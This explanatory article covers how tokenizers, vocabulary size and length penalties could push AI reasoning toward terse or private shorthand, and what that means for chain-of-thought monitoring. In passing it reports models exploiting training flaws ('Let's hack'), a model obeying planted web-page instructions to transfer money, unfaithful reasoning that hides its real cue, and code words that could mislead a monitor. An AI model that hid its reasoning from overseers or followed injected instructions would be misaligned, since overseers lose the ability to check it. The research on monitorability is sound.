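# How tokenizers, vocabularies and length penalties affect the readability of AI reasoning

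## What are tokens, chains of thought and length penalties?

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a symbol or a single byte. The tokenizer is the fixed procedure that splits input text into tokens and joins output tokens back into text. The vocabulary is the list of tokens a model can use.

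Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The people who oversee these models want to read that reasoning, but those who run or rent the models pay for it by the token, so they have a reason to want it shorter.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, using it to build words out of smaller pieces. Translation models of the time typically had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any others, which was a serious problem in German, where writers freely coin long compounds.

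The procedure starts from single characters, counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats. The sample code in their paper uses a tiny text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The vocabulary starts with the ten different letters in these words. The pairs "es" and "st" tie for most common, with nine occurrences each. The code merges "es" first, which makes it the eleventh entry. The table shows the next few rounds, and its last column shows what happens to "lowest", which is not in the sample.

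| Round | Pair merged | Occurrences | Vocabulary size | "lowest" in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | n/a | 10 | l / o / w / e / s / t |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | 11 | l / o / w / es / t |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | 12 | l / o / w / est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | 13 | lo / w / est |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | 14 | low / est |

After four merges, "lowest" takes two tokens instead of six. (The original code also marks the end of each word, but the table omits these marks.) The designer decides when to stop, and the final vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges. Most tokenizers today start from bytes rather than letters so that they can encode any text in any script, one byte at a time if necessary.

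Strings that occur often in the sample text become tokens, so a long but common word may take one token while a short, rare one takes three. Merges normally stop at the edge of a word. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) point out in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* that "of the" takes at least two tokens under the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, however often the two words occur together. A few newer tokenizers, including theirs, allow tokens that span a phrase.

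Vocabularies have grown several times over since 2015. At the lower end of the current range, DeepSeek V4 has 129,280 entries, according to NVIDIA's software documentation page *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) gives 131,072 for Mistral 3 and 200,000 for Meta's Llama 4. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Korean company Upstage chose 196,608 for its model Solar Open because the larger table adds almost no overhead in a model of that size. GPT-4o's tokenizer has 200,019 entries, and Arimbur and colleagues describe it as the one OpenAI's current models use. Alibaba's model card for *Qwen3.5 4B* lists 248,320, including some padding, and Google's card for *Gemma 4 31B* lists about 262,000.

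A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary generally needs fewer tokens for the same text. Arimbur and colleagues cut one of their own tokenizers to different sizes and compared it with GPT-4o's on English sentences. Theirs needed 1.24 times as many tokens with 65,536 entries, and 1.07 times as many with 262,144. But vocabulary size is only a rough guide to how much text fits in a token. *Tokka-Bench* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers across 100 human languages and 20 programming languages, found that Google's Gemma 3 (262,000 entries) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (200,000) average almost the same amount of text per token, 4.30 and 4.25 bytes. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 164,000 entries but averages only 3.19 bytes, because so many of its entries are for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

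### Why every token costs something

A language model produces text one token at a time. On each run, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 50-token answer, it runs 5,050 times, and almost all of the computation goes into the reasoning.

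Memory use also grows with length, since the system stores intermediate results for every token already in the text. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) reports that Gemma 3's tokenizer uses 0.314 tokens per character of Croatian, while a tokenizer fitted to the language uses 0.242. For the same text, the fitted tokenizer therefore reduces both the number of runs and the stored results by 23%.

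Companies that sell access to models mostly bill per token, so customers also pay more for a long chain of thought. They wait longer for the answer too, and the reasoning uses up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once.

### What training does to a chain of thought

Models write out their working because it lets them solve harder problems. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down intermediate results in a hard maths problem. A model can only think so far in a single run, and writing down a result lets it use that result in the next run.

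*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces the limit to the transformer, the architecture that nearly all leading models share. Within a run, information passes upward through a stack of layers and cannot travel back down. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes a token and reads it on the next run. Any long enough series of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

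An ordinary model will write out some reasoning if prompted to. Reasoning models get much better at this through outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a complete attempt at a problem (a rollout) for its final result. Suppose a model attempts an equation eight times and gets the right answer three times. Training then makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely, including those in the reasoning. If one of the three contained an odd abbreviation or a half-sentence in another language, that also becomes a little more likely, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

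Korbak and colleagues treat the chain of thought as something close to the model's internal activations, because training shapes it only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They argue that training makes the chain of thought useful for producing a high-reward output, but that this may not make it useful to a monitor trying to predict what the model will do.

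The working is readable mainly because a model learns to predict enormous quantities of human writing before any reinforcement learning, and the habits of that writing carry over. Korbak and colleagues call this a natural language prior. A reward for correct answers does nothing to maintain it, and they cite older experiments in which language models trained further on outcomes alone drifted away from legible English.

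A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer rollouts, so the shorter of two correct rollouts gets a higher reward. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so the model can reduce it by cutting repetition, useful steps or words that grammar requires.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

People who complain that a model's reasoning is "unreadable" may mean several things, and the differences matter for judging compression.

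Legibility is how easily a human or another model can read and follow the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 to 4 for a human reader. The reasoning must be in the language of the question, so a flawless proof in Chinese scores 0 if the user asked in English. The score does not depend on how good the reasoning is. A muddled chain of thought that tries three wrong approaches can score 4 if the reader can follow it.

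A chain of thought is faithful if it states what led the model to its answer. For example, a multiple-choice question might include a remark that a professor favours option B. The model might pick B because of the remark, but write four lines of algebra that arrive at B and never mention the professor. This text is legible but misleading. Faithfulness is very hard to measure because, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check the text against it.

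Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that obeys instructions an attacker has planted on a web page, and writes "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". That line is enough for a monitor to flag the behaviour, even if the rest of the chain of thought leaves out a good deal. A monitor would catch "Site says send money. sending" just as easily, despite the poor English.

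Emmons and colleagues also measure what they call coverage, which is whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer. They score it separately from legibility, so the Chinese proof gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Anwar and colleagues argue that a monitor needs both, so they multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives zero overall if either score is zero. Shortening can reduce coverage if the model omits steps, even when its sentences stay clear, or reduce legibility if the model keeps every step but writes in private shorthand.

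The reasoning models of 2025 already wrote highly legible chains of thought. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the working of five of them on difficult benchmark problems, and average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted only problems that the models solved, to keep confusion from affecting the scores, so the results are less informative about long agentic tasks that go wrong.

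### Why safety researchers want to read it

In a joint position paper, Korbak and more than forty other researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argue that systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity for safety. An automated monitor can read the chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, and the developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. When models exploited flaws in their training tasks, their chains of thought often included explicit phrases such as "Let's hack". Researchers have also used chains of thought to discover that a test was faulty, or that the model had identified the task as a test.

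The argument has two parts, and the first is stronger. On hard tasks a model has to think out loud, because the computation does not fit into a single run of the model. On easier tasks it only tends to. Korbak and colleagues list a length penalty among the things that could weaken this tendency, by causing a model to skip important steps. The model would still have to write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks, but a person might not be able to decode it.

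Korbak and colleagues also call the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile. More reinforcement learning may move the text further from ordinary language. Developers may grade the chain of thought directly, for style or brevity, and so make it a worse record of how the model reached its decision. Training on final answers may also change the chain of thought, because the same network writes both. New architectures may let models reason without writing. Korbak and colleagues concede that monitoring misses some misbehaviour even now, and they ask developers to consider monitorability when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

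Others have since raised the same worry. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could make it impossible to monitor a model's reasoning this way. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause. The architectural threat became a public dispute in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. As Hashim recounts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Tokenizers bear mainly on a different problem, which is reasoning that the model writes down in shorthand.

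The suspicion that the price of tokens spoils the readability of reasoning rests on a chain of five claims, of which the mechanics of tokenizers and models establish only the first:

1. Tokens cost money and time.
2. Training passes that cost on to the model, through a length penalty or by some less direct route.
3. The model responds by compressing what it writes.
4. Compression makes the text harder for people and monitors to follow.
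5. The tokenizer changes how much of this happens, because it determines which wordings are cheap.

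## Why would a price per token favour terse or unusual wording?

The main reason to expect a model to compress its reasoning when tokens are penalized comes from information theory, which measures how much of a message a reader could not have predicted. By that measure, the tokens in a chain of thought carry only a small part of the information they could.

### How much a token could carry

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token just before writing it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits, and a certain token has none. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next:

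H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. If four tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, H is 2 bits. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 bits.

Entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, in which case it equals log₂ of the vocabulary size. The maximum is 15 bits per token for a vocabulary of 32,768 entries and about 17.6 bits for the 200,019 entries of GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a vocabulary about six times as large raises the maximum by less than three bits.

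Actual reasoning carries far less information per token than the vocabulary allows. *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 1.27 bits per token outside common stock phrases for QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model whose vocabulary allows 17.2 bits. The information is also spread very unevenly across tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote more than a million tokens on competition maths problems. Half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. The most predictable tokens were word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The least predictable were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which mark points where the reasoning could go in several directions.

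At 1.27 bits each, 1,000 tokens of reasoning hold 1,270 bits, which 74 tokens could hold if each carried as many bits as possible. But no model could save computation this way in practice. The 1.27 bits are what remains unpredictable to a reader that already has QwQ's weights, so unpacking the 74 tokens would mean running QwQ once for each of the original 1,000, which is the work a shorter text should avoid.

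A low-entropy token can still be useful. Once a model has worked out that 17 × 24 is 408, the digits of "408" are almost certain and carry close to zero bits, yet the next step may depend on having them in the text. The solution of an equation follows entirely from the equation, so the working would give a perfect predictor no information. The gap between 1.27 and 17.2 bits shows room for compression, but it doesn't show that anything leads a model to compress its reasoning.

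### Shannon's codes and the price of a token

Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 shows that no code can use fewer bits per symbol, on average, than the entropy of the source. A good code comes close to that limit by giving common symbols short codewords and rare symbols long ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E.

Zouhar, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel*, apply this to tokenizers. They treat tokens as messages sent over an error-free channel, so only code length matters. They define a tokenizer's efficiency as the average length of the best possible code for its tokens, divided by the length of a uniform code, which uses log₂ of the vocabulary size in bits for every token. In their example, six tokens with fairly even frequencies have an entropy of 2.50 bits and an efficiency of 97%. Adding six rare tokens raises the entropy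 to 3.08 bits but lowers the efficiency to 86%, because the uniform code now has to cover twelve tokens.

Billing by the token works like the uniform code, which gives every symbol the same length, so a comma costs as much as the digit that determines the answer. One of Shannon's codes would use very few bits for words that everyone expects, but a customer who pays by the token pays full price for them.

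More bits per token do not prove that reasoning is denser. Efficiency in this sense depends only on how often each token occurs, so it misses redundancy that comes from context. In "on the other hand", for example, the last word is almost certain after the first three. Efficiency also varies with the text. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) found that one tokenizer can use very different shares of its capacity on different data. Efficiency is also easy to inflate. *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel* (2024) replaces a token with several interchangeable copies of itself, which raises the entropy without changing the text's meaning.

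### What a flat price removes first

A length penalty in training implicitly treats all tokens as equally probable, as Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) show in *Reasoning as Compression*. The paper starts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty for the information in the reasoning. The penalty for each token is its surprisal under a second language model, which stays fixed during training. The paper then replaces this second model with one that gives each of the V tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, 1/V. The penalty is then log V per token and T log V for a chain of T tokens, which is an ordinary length penalty. The paper calls this a "flat tax".

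Take the sentence "The amount left is therefore 36", and suppose that each word and number is one token. Deleting either "therefore" or "36" saves one token, but without "36" the model may get the next step wrong and lose the reward for a correct answer. Deleting "therefore" doesn't affect the next step, so over many rollouts, those that omit it score slightly higher on average, and training makes them more likely. Predictable words are the first candidates for removal because the model doesn't need them written out.

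A flat price per token also removes some useful reasoning. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives this from a reward of Acc(L) − λL, where Acc(L) is the accuracy at length L and λ is the price of a token. The reward is highest at the length where one more token would add exactly λ to accuracy. For any price above zero, that length is shorter than the one where accuracy levels off and another token adds nothing, so training cuts some reasoning that was improving accuracy.

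The derivation assumes that only length matters. A flat penalty per token favours terse wording only because a model that can express the same steps in fewer tokens can reduce its penalty without losing accuracy.

Training with a length penalty may not remove the right words. Massoli and colleagues trained small maths models with either a flat penalty per token or a penalty based on each token's surprisal. One of the models, DeepScaleR-1.5B, solved 49.9% of problems with the surprisal penalty and 46.0% with the flat penalty, at nearly equal length. The most accurate flat-penalty version of this model produced 12.2 signs of redundancy per thousand tokens, compared with 7.5 under the surprisal penalty. This is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a flat penalty removes padding first. Padding is the safest thing to cut, but a length penalty doesn't help the model tell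 padding from substance.

When the penalty depends on surprisal, a predictable "the" adds almost nothing to it, so the model has little reason to drop the word. An unexpected "wait" adds a lot, and a private code word would add even more, because a model of ordinary language would hardly ever predict it. Massoli and colleagues report that the shortened reasoning stayed fluent. So a preference for broken grammar comes from penalising every token equally, rather than from penalising reasoning itself.

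### Three ways to shorten a step

A model can write less by leaving out steps, dropping predictable words, or using private shorthand. Suppose a full step reads: "Ana has 50 euros but must keep 14 for the bus, so she can spend 36. Pens cost 3 euros each, so she can buy 12." The table shows how each method might shorten it.

| Method | The step | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out steps | "Ana can buy 12 pens." | Easy to read, but there is no working to check. |
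| Drop predictable words | "50 − 14 bus = 36. 36 / 3 = 12 pens." | Takes more effort, but every step is there. |
| Recode | "Harbour 50 14 3: 12." | Impossible to follow without knowing that "harbour" now means "set aside the reserved sum and divide the rest by the price". |

Private shorthand may also mislead a monitor. The monitor might read "harbour" in its usual English sense, whereas it would at least notice that it could not read a string of random symbols.

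A flat price rewards all three methods equally, token for token. How much each could save is an empirical question, and ordinary terseness can save a great deal. Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, gave several language models 31 different instructions, most of them meant to shorten their reasoning. These are some of GPT-4o's results on a set of maths questions:

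| Instruction | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Only use numbers or equations | 222 | 79% |
| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Only give the final answer | 10 | 42% |

An instruction to abandon proper grammar cut the text by two thirds and lowered accuracy by two points. The result is ugly but readable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same instruction, began one solution with "lemme help u with this z18 is group". Accuracy fell more for Llama 3.3 70B, from 74% to 68%.

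Across nearly all the instructions, accuracy depended on the number of tokens much more than on the style. This suggests that an exotic style has no advantage over a plain one of the same length. However, Lee and colleagues only prompted their models, which are older than today's reasoning models. Long training under a length penalty might reduce token use in ways that an instruction cannot.

They also found that most questions had a minimum length, which they call token complexity. On one problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens. With two exceptions, every instruction that produced a longer text led to the right answer, and every one that produced a shorter text led to a wrong answer. The minimum is much the same for dense and wordy styles, which suggests that tokens matter for more than the information in them, since a dense style should otherwise need fewer.

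### Tokens also buy computation

Every token, whatever it is, gives the model one more position at which to compute. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether the extra positions help even when the tokens mean nothing. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model sees a list of short strings of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of twelve, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing. With a row of dots as filler before the answer, accuracy was 100%. On a second puzzle, accuracy was 78.7% without working, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written working.

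The dots carry no information, but the model's layers still run at each one. One dot can add the first and second strings, the next can add the first and third, and so on. The layer above checks whether a third string completes any of these sums, and the final position collects the results.

This works only for problems that split into parts the model can handle in parallel. If each step depends on the one before, the model has to write its results down, and a dot cannot record them. The skill was also hard to teach. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on longer lists, no better than models without dots. Models succeeded only when half of their training examples included the parallel comparisons written out. Large commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler.

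Many newer models do gain from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems without writing out any reasoning. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed between the problem and the answer. Filler can also lower accuracy. On a set of arithmetic problems, it reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

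Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) found a much larger gain on small systems of equations, where filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Across four kinds of task and two models, they could recover the intermediate values from the model's internal state at the filler positions in 82% to 94% of cases. When they transplanted these states from one problem to another, the model's answer shifted towards that of the first problem, so the model was using them.

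Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found gains from filler of up to 13 percentage points, which varied with the model, the task and the choice of filler. Extra computation may not explain the whole gain. On a multiplication task, filler still helped when they stopped the filler positions from reading the question, so those positions could not have been working on that particular problem.

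The filler experiments weaken the argument that a length penalty favours terse wording. If a model computes something useful while it writes "therefore", dropping the word slightly reduces its accuracy, and the penalty has to outweigh that loss. The experiments also make a word's meaning less important, since a word that helps only by taking up a position would help just as much if it were a different word. But a flat penalty per token is the same for a dot as for a one-token word, and a word can hold a result as well as provide a position. A length penalty therefore gives a model no reason to pad its reasoning with dots, and some reason to make each token both hold a result and provide a position.

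### The text bottleneck

Some researchers expect the pressure for efficiency to push models beyond terse wording to reasoning without words, often called neuralese. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post from the research group Aether, first argues for such a change on the grounds that a model loses information whenever it writes a token. At each position, a model passes thousands of numbers from layer to layer, but the token it writes holds at most 17 or 18 bits, about as much as one of those numbers. A model with 5,000 such numbers of 16 bits each would reduce 80,000 bits to fewer than 18.

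This comparison exaggerates the loss. The 80,000 bits are storage space, and nobody knows how much of it holds information the next step uses. When processing a later position, a model can also look up its internal results from earlier positions, as it does with filler. Results have to pass through the text only if they are needed in lower layers than the ones that produced them.

The post also gives reasons to doubt that models will abandon words. Nearly all the text available for training spells out its reasoning in human language, and no comparable store of wordless reasoning exists. Separate units such as words may be more reliable than a continuous stream of numbers, because errors are easier to correct. A model that reasoned without words would still have to translate its thoughts into language to write essays, emails and code for people. The post calls natural language a strong local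 optimum, meaning that better methods may exist but every small step away from it makes things worse.

A length penalty can push a model to use more of the 17.6 bits available per token, but only a different architecture can get around that limit. The idea of a local optimum is more relevant here because it also applies to private shorthand.

### Finding a private code by trial

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already happens to write. For "harbour" to acquire its new meaning, some rollout would first have to use the word in that place, which a model trained on human text will almost never do. The model would then have to read "harbour" and carry out the right procedure, although nothing has taught it to. Until it can, adding the word makes the rollout one token longer and no more likely to be correct, so the penalty discourages it. The model has to learn to write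 the word and to respond to it at the same time, because neither habit helps without the other. Dropping "the" needs no such coordination, because the model has seen many notes and headlines without articles and can already follow them.

Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, show that a private code can work but is hard to find. They added 64 meaningless tokens to Qwen3-8B's vocabulary and made the model reason only in these before answering. Training began with a warm-up in which the model could use a written solution when producing the new tokens, but only the question and those tokens when producing the answer, so it had to encode the solution's content in them. After the warm-up and a round of reinforcement learning, the model solved 90.8% of a set of maths problems with an average of 144 tokens. The same model trained to reason in words solved 92.6%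 with 1,671 tokens.

Without the warm-up, the model reached only 82.0% accuracy after reinforcement learning, against 82.4% for the original model. It used a tenth as many tokens, but the code did not improve its accuracy. The test was harsh in one respect, because the new tokens started with random meanings, whereas a model that drifts into shorthand can start with words it knows.

A model that starts from known words can shorten its wording more gradually. "Subtract the money for the bus" could become "minus bus money", then "minus bus", and finally "bus". The model can understand each version because it resembles the previous one, and each saves tokens immediately. A reader who sees only the last version may not understand it. The theory doesn't rule this out, and a long training run with a heavy penalty would leave time for many such steps.

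The weakest step in the argument is therefore the one from terse wording to private wording. A flat penalty per token clearly rewards a model for skipping steps and dropping predictable words, and the model can do both from the start of training. Private shorthand would earn the same reward, but the model can reach it only through small changes, each of which it must still be able to read. Strange words in a chain of thought are not enough to show that this has happened. If a word is there to save tokens, the passage should use fewer tokens than the plain wording it replaced, which anyone with the tokenizer can check.

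## How does the vocabulary set the cost of a piece of reasoning?

Whether a wording saves tokens depends on how common its words were in the tokenizer's sample text, and word length is a poor guide. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) gives examples from the vocabularies of open models. "Unbelievable" has twelve letters and takes one token. "Repaid" has six and takes two (re / paid), as do the names "Jubilee" (Jub / ilee) and "Dormer" (Dorm / er).

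Shorthand that looks compact to a person can therefore take more tokens than the full word. In the 14-entry vocabulary built earlier, "lowest" takes two tokens, but the abbreviation "lwst" takes four because none of the merges applies to it. Real vocabularies have entries for familiar abbreviations, but a tokenizer usually splits an invented one into several tokens. So a penalty on tokens gives a model little reason to drop vowels. It favours common words spelled out in full, which helps readers. It also favours common words as the material for a private code, since "harbour" takes the same number of tokens in an invented sense as in its usual one.

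### Numbers

Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. Qwen's gives every digit its own token, while GPT-4o's groups up to three digits into one token. The seven digits in "17 × 24 = 408" take seven tokens with Qwen's tokenizer and three with GPT-4o's.

Grouping digits uses fewer tokens than giving each digit its own, but it can make arithmetic harder. Suppose a model has to add 8500 and 4600, and its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. The numbers become 850 / 0 and 460 / 0, and their sum, 13100, becomes 131 / 00. The model has to write 131 first, although 850 + 460 is 1310, so the groups in the answer don't line up with those in the question. Grouping from the right gives 8 / 500 and 4 / 600, with 13 / 100 as the sum. The model can then add the last groups, carry one, and add the first groups, much as a person would. Dates have a similar problem. Grouping from the left splits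 20261205 into 202 / 612 / 05, and the middle token mixes the end of the year with the month.

Ayoobi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which grouping digits differently substantially changed models' accuracy and the kinds of error they made. They also cite findings that typos, extra spaces and rare characters can change how a tokenizer splits a text, and therefore how the model behaves. A developer can avoid uneven groups by using one token per digit, but a long number then takes up to three times as many tokens.

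### Logic symbols

Logical notation is compact on the page but can take many tokens. A byte-based tokenizer splits a symbol into bytes if the symbol is too rare to have its own vocabulary entry. In UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, the sign for "not" (¬) takes two bytes, and the signs for "exclusive or" (⊕) and "not equal" (≠) take three each. In the worst case, each byte becomes a separate token, so ⊕ takes three tokens.

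Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, trained a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model to reason through nine kinds of puzzle. The model had a vocabulary of 131,072 entries and a limit of 7,680 tokens per response. Patel wrote all of the example reasoning in plain ASCII, the basic letters, digits and punctuation on an English keyboard, because the symbols for logical operators would have broken up into rare multi-byte tokens. He spelled out XOR and NOT as words and wrote "!=" for inequality.

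The rarity of the tokens matters as well as their number, because a model has had little training on rare ones. In this case, the notation that uses fewer tokens is also easier for most people to read. But Patel's choice was a precaution and not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the symbols would have harmed accuracy.

Clean notation did not make the hardest puzzles solvable. In these, symbols stand for digits and the solver has to work out which is which. Accuracy stayed between 1% and 7% across eleven designs for the written reasoning, even though the arithmetic was correct on 97% to 100% of the lines Patel checked. The model went wrong in the conclusions it drew. On one line, it correctly worked out that 6*4 ends in 4, the digit it was looking for, and then wrote that nothing matched. When Patel revealed the digit for each symbol, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.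 The difficulty was mostly in working out which digit each symbol stood for, and no choice of tokens would have removed that step.

### Code identifiers

The coding company Playcode compared Claude's tokenizer with OpenAI's 200,000-entry tokenizer. Claude's needed 1.40 times as many tokens for English prose, 1.50 times as many for Python and 1.73 times as many for TypeScript, a language common in web development. At that rate, 1,000 characters of TypeScript take about 236 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 408 with Claude's. Playcode suggests that OpenAI's sample contained a lot of web code, so that many identifiers (names for parts of a program, such as "getUserByEmail", that run several words together) became single tokens.

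The gap between human languages can be much wider. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) found that GPT-2's tokenizer used 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, although some newer tokenizers keep the ratio below four.

### One text, several cuts

A tokenizer always cuts a given text the same way, but many other token sequences can produce the same text when joined. In the 14-entry vocabulary, the first half of "lowest" can be low, lo / w or l / o / w, and the second half can be est, es / t or e / s / t. Of the nine possible cuts, the standard one, low / est, takes two tokens, and the others take three to six.

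A tokenizer splits a prompt into tokens in a standard way, but the model can write the same text using a different split. A reader can't tell which split the model used, because the letters are identical.

Ayoobi and colleagues found that models do sometimes split words into non-standard tokens. They put brackets around 5% of the words in news articles, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and told open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace only the bracketed words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes returned the original word in different tokens, which the researchers call a "phantom edit". "Unbelievable" came back as un / bel / ievable, "Dormer" as D / orm / er, and "HIV" as H / IV.

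For one model, Gemma3-4B, they compared the number of tokens before and after each phantom edit:

| Tokens in the returned word | Share of phantom edits |
|---|---|
| The same number | about 78% |
| More | about 19.7% |
| Fewer | 2.3% |

In 72% of phantom edits, the model swapped one single token for another, so the token count didn't change. Many vocabularies have two entries for a common word, one that begins with a space and one that doesn't, and the paper identifies swaps between the two as a main cause. The brackets may account for some of these swaps, since a word directly after a bracket has no space before it.

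When the number of tokens did change, it rose more than eight times as often as it fell. A length penalty should discourage those longer ways of splitting the text, because they use more tokens without adding anything to it. The penalty has no effect on the choice between two single-token versions of "February".

The instruction to change a word may itself have prompted the non-standard cuts, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are in ordinary reasoning. Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the models treated a change of tokens as a successful edit. As evidence, they blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits and reran the test. Phantom edits fell to between 0% and 5% of outcomes, and the models more often produced a different word. This suggests that the models could do the task, but it doesn't show why they had chosen the blocked tokens earlier.

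### What a customer pays for

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists output tokens at $40 per million for Claude Fable 5.2 and $20 per million for Claude Opus 5.5. Reasoning counts as output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. On Fable 5.2, a response with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer therefore costs about 20 cents, of which the answer accounts for a fifth of a cent.

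Customers pay for reasoning even when they can't read it. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic returned a summary of the reasoning but charged for every token of the full version. Google's price for Gemini 2.5 Flash also included thinking tokens, according to the price list quoted in a developer forum post, *Do thinkingBudget tokens count toward billed output in Gemini 2.5 Flash?*

### The new tokenizer of Claude Opus 4.7

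In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, which it said "improves how the model processes text". The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Anthropic warned that the same input could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content.

Several people checked the counts. The programmer Simon Willison ran texts through Anthropic's own counting service, as Willison (2026) describes in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*. The system prompt of Opus 4.7, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, took 5,039 tokens under the old tokenizer and 7,335 under the new one. A post on a personal site, *opus 4.7* (2026), compared 53 languages and 12 types of data. These are some of their results:

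| Text | New count relative to old | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers such as getUserByEmail | 1.51 | *opus 4.7* |
| Opus 4.7 system prompt | 1.46 | Willison |
| English prose | 1.31 | *opus 4.7* |
| Source code | 1.22 | *opus 4.7* |
| A 30-page PDF, mostly text | 1.08 | Willison |
| Digits, Russian, Arabic, Chinese | 1.00 | *opus 4.7* |

Some texts thus exceeded the range Anthropic gave. The post attributes this to Anthropic removing many vocabulary entries for long English strings, so the model now writes several short tokens in place of one long one. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but Anthropic has not confirmed it there.

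Bills rose by less than the token counts. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests on to many models, keeps its own count, in which every four ordinary characters make one token. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville used this count to compare customers' requests before and after they switched from Opus 4.6. Anthropic's count rose by 32% to 45% relative to OpenRouter's, while costs rose by 12% to 27% for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. Many of the extra tokens came from text that Anthropic had stored from an earlier request, which it bills at a 90% discount. For shorter prompts, costs fell by 1.6% because the typical response was 62% shorter.

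That discount applies only to input, and reasoning is output. Summerville found a similar rise in output tokens, although some of it may come from differences in what the two models write.

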